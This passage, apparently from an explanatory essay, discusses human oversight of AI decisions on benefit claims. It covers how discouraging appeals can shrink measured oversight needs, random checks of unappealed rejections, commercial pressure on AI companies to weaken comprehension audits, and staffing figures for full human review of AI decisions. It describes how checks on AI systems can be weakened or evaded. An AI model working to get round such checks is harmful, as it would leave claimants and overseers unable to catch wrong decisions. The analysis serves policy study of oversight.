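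The need can also shrink without anyone editing the list. If the agency makes appeals so difficult that only 1 percent of decisions are appealed, the budget falls by 2,000 hours at the higher volume. Canada's poverty line has the same weakness, because its rent figures depend on what low-income families pay. To guard against this, the agency could include rejected claims that were never appealed in its random checks. If many of those rejections are wrong, the appeal rate is low because claimants have given up.

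Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies would face similar pressure to weaken comprehension audits, because a company with easier audits could move faster than its rivals. They hope that independent auditors and published results would help, but think the strongest protection would be an outside requirement on all the competing companies.

If people can't meet the standard, Lin and colleagues would change the system or the human role, or move the responsibility elsewhere. Moving responsibility is fairer to a caseworker who would otherwise take the blame for decisions nobody could check, but on its own it gives claimants no more control. The agency could instead limit the AI system to 200,000 decisions a month, which 33 staff can oversee in full. The other 200,000 claims would have to wait, or the agency would need about 833 more staff to decide them by hand. Overseeing all 400,000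 AI decisions would take 30 more staff.
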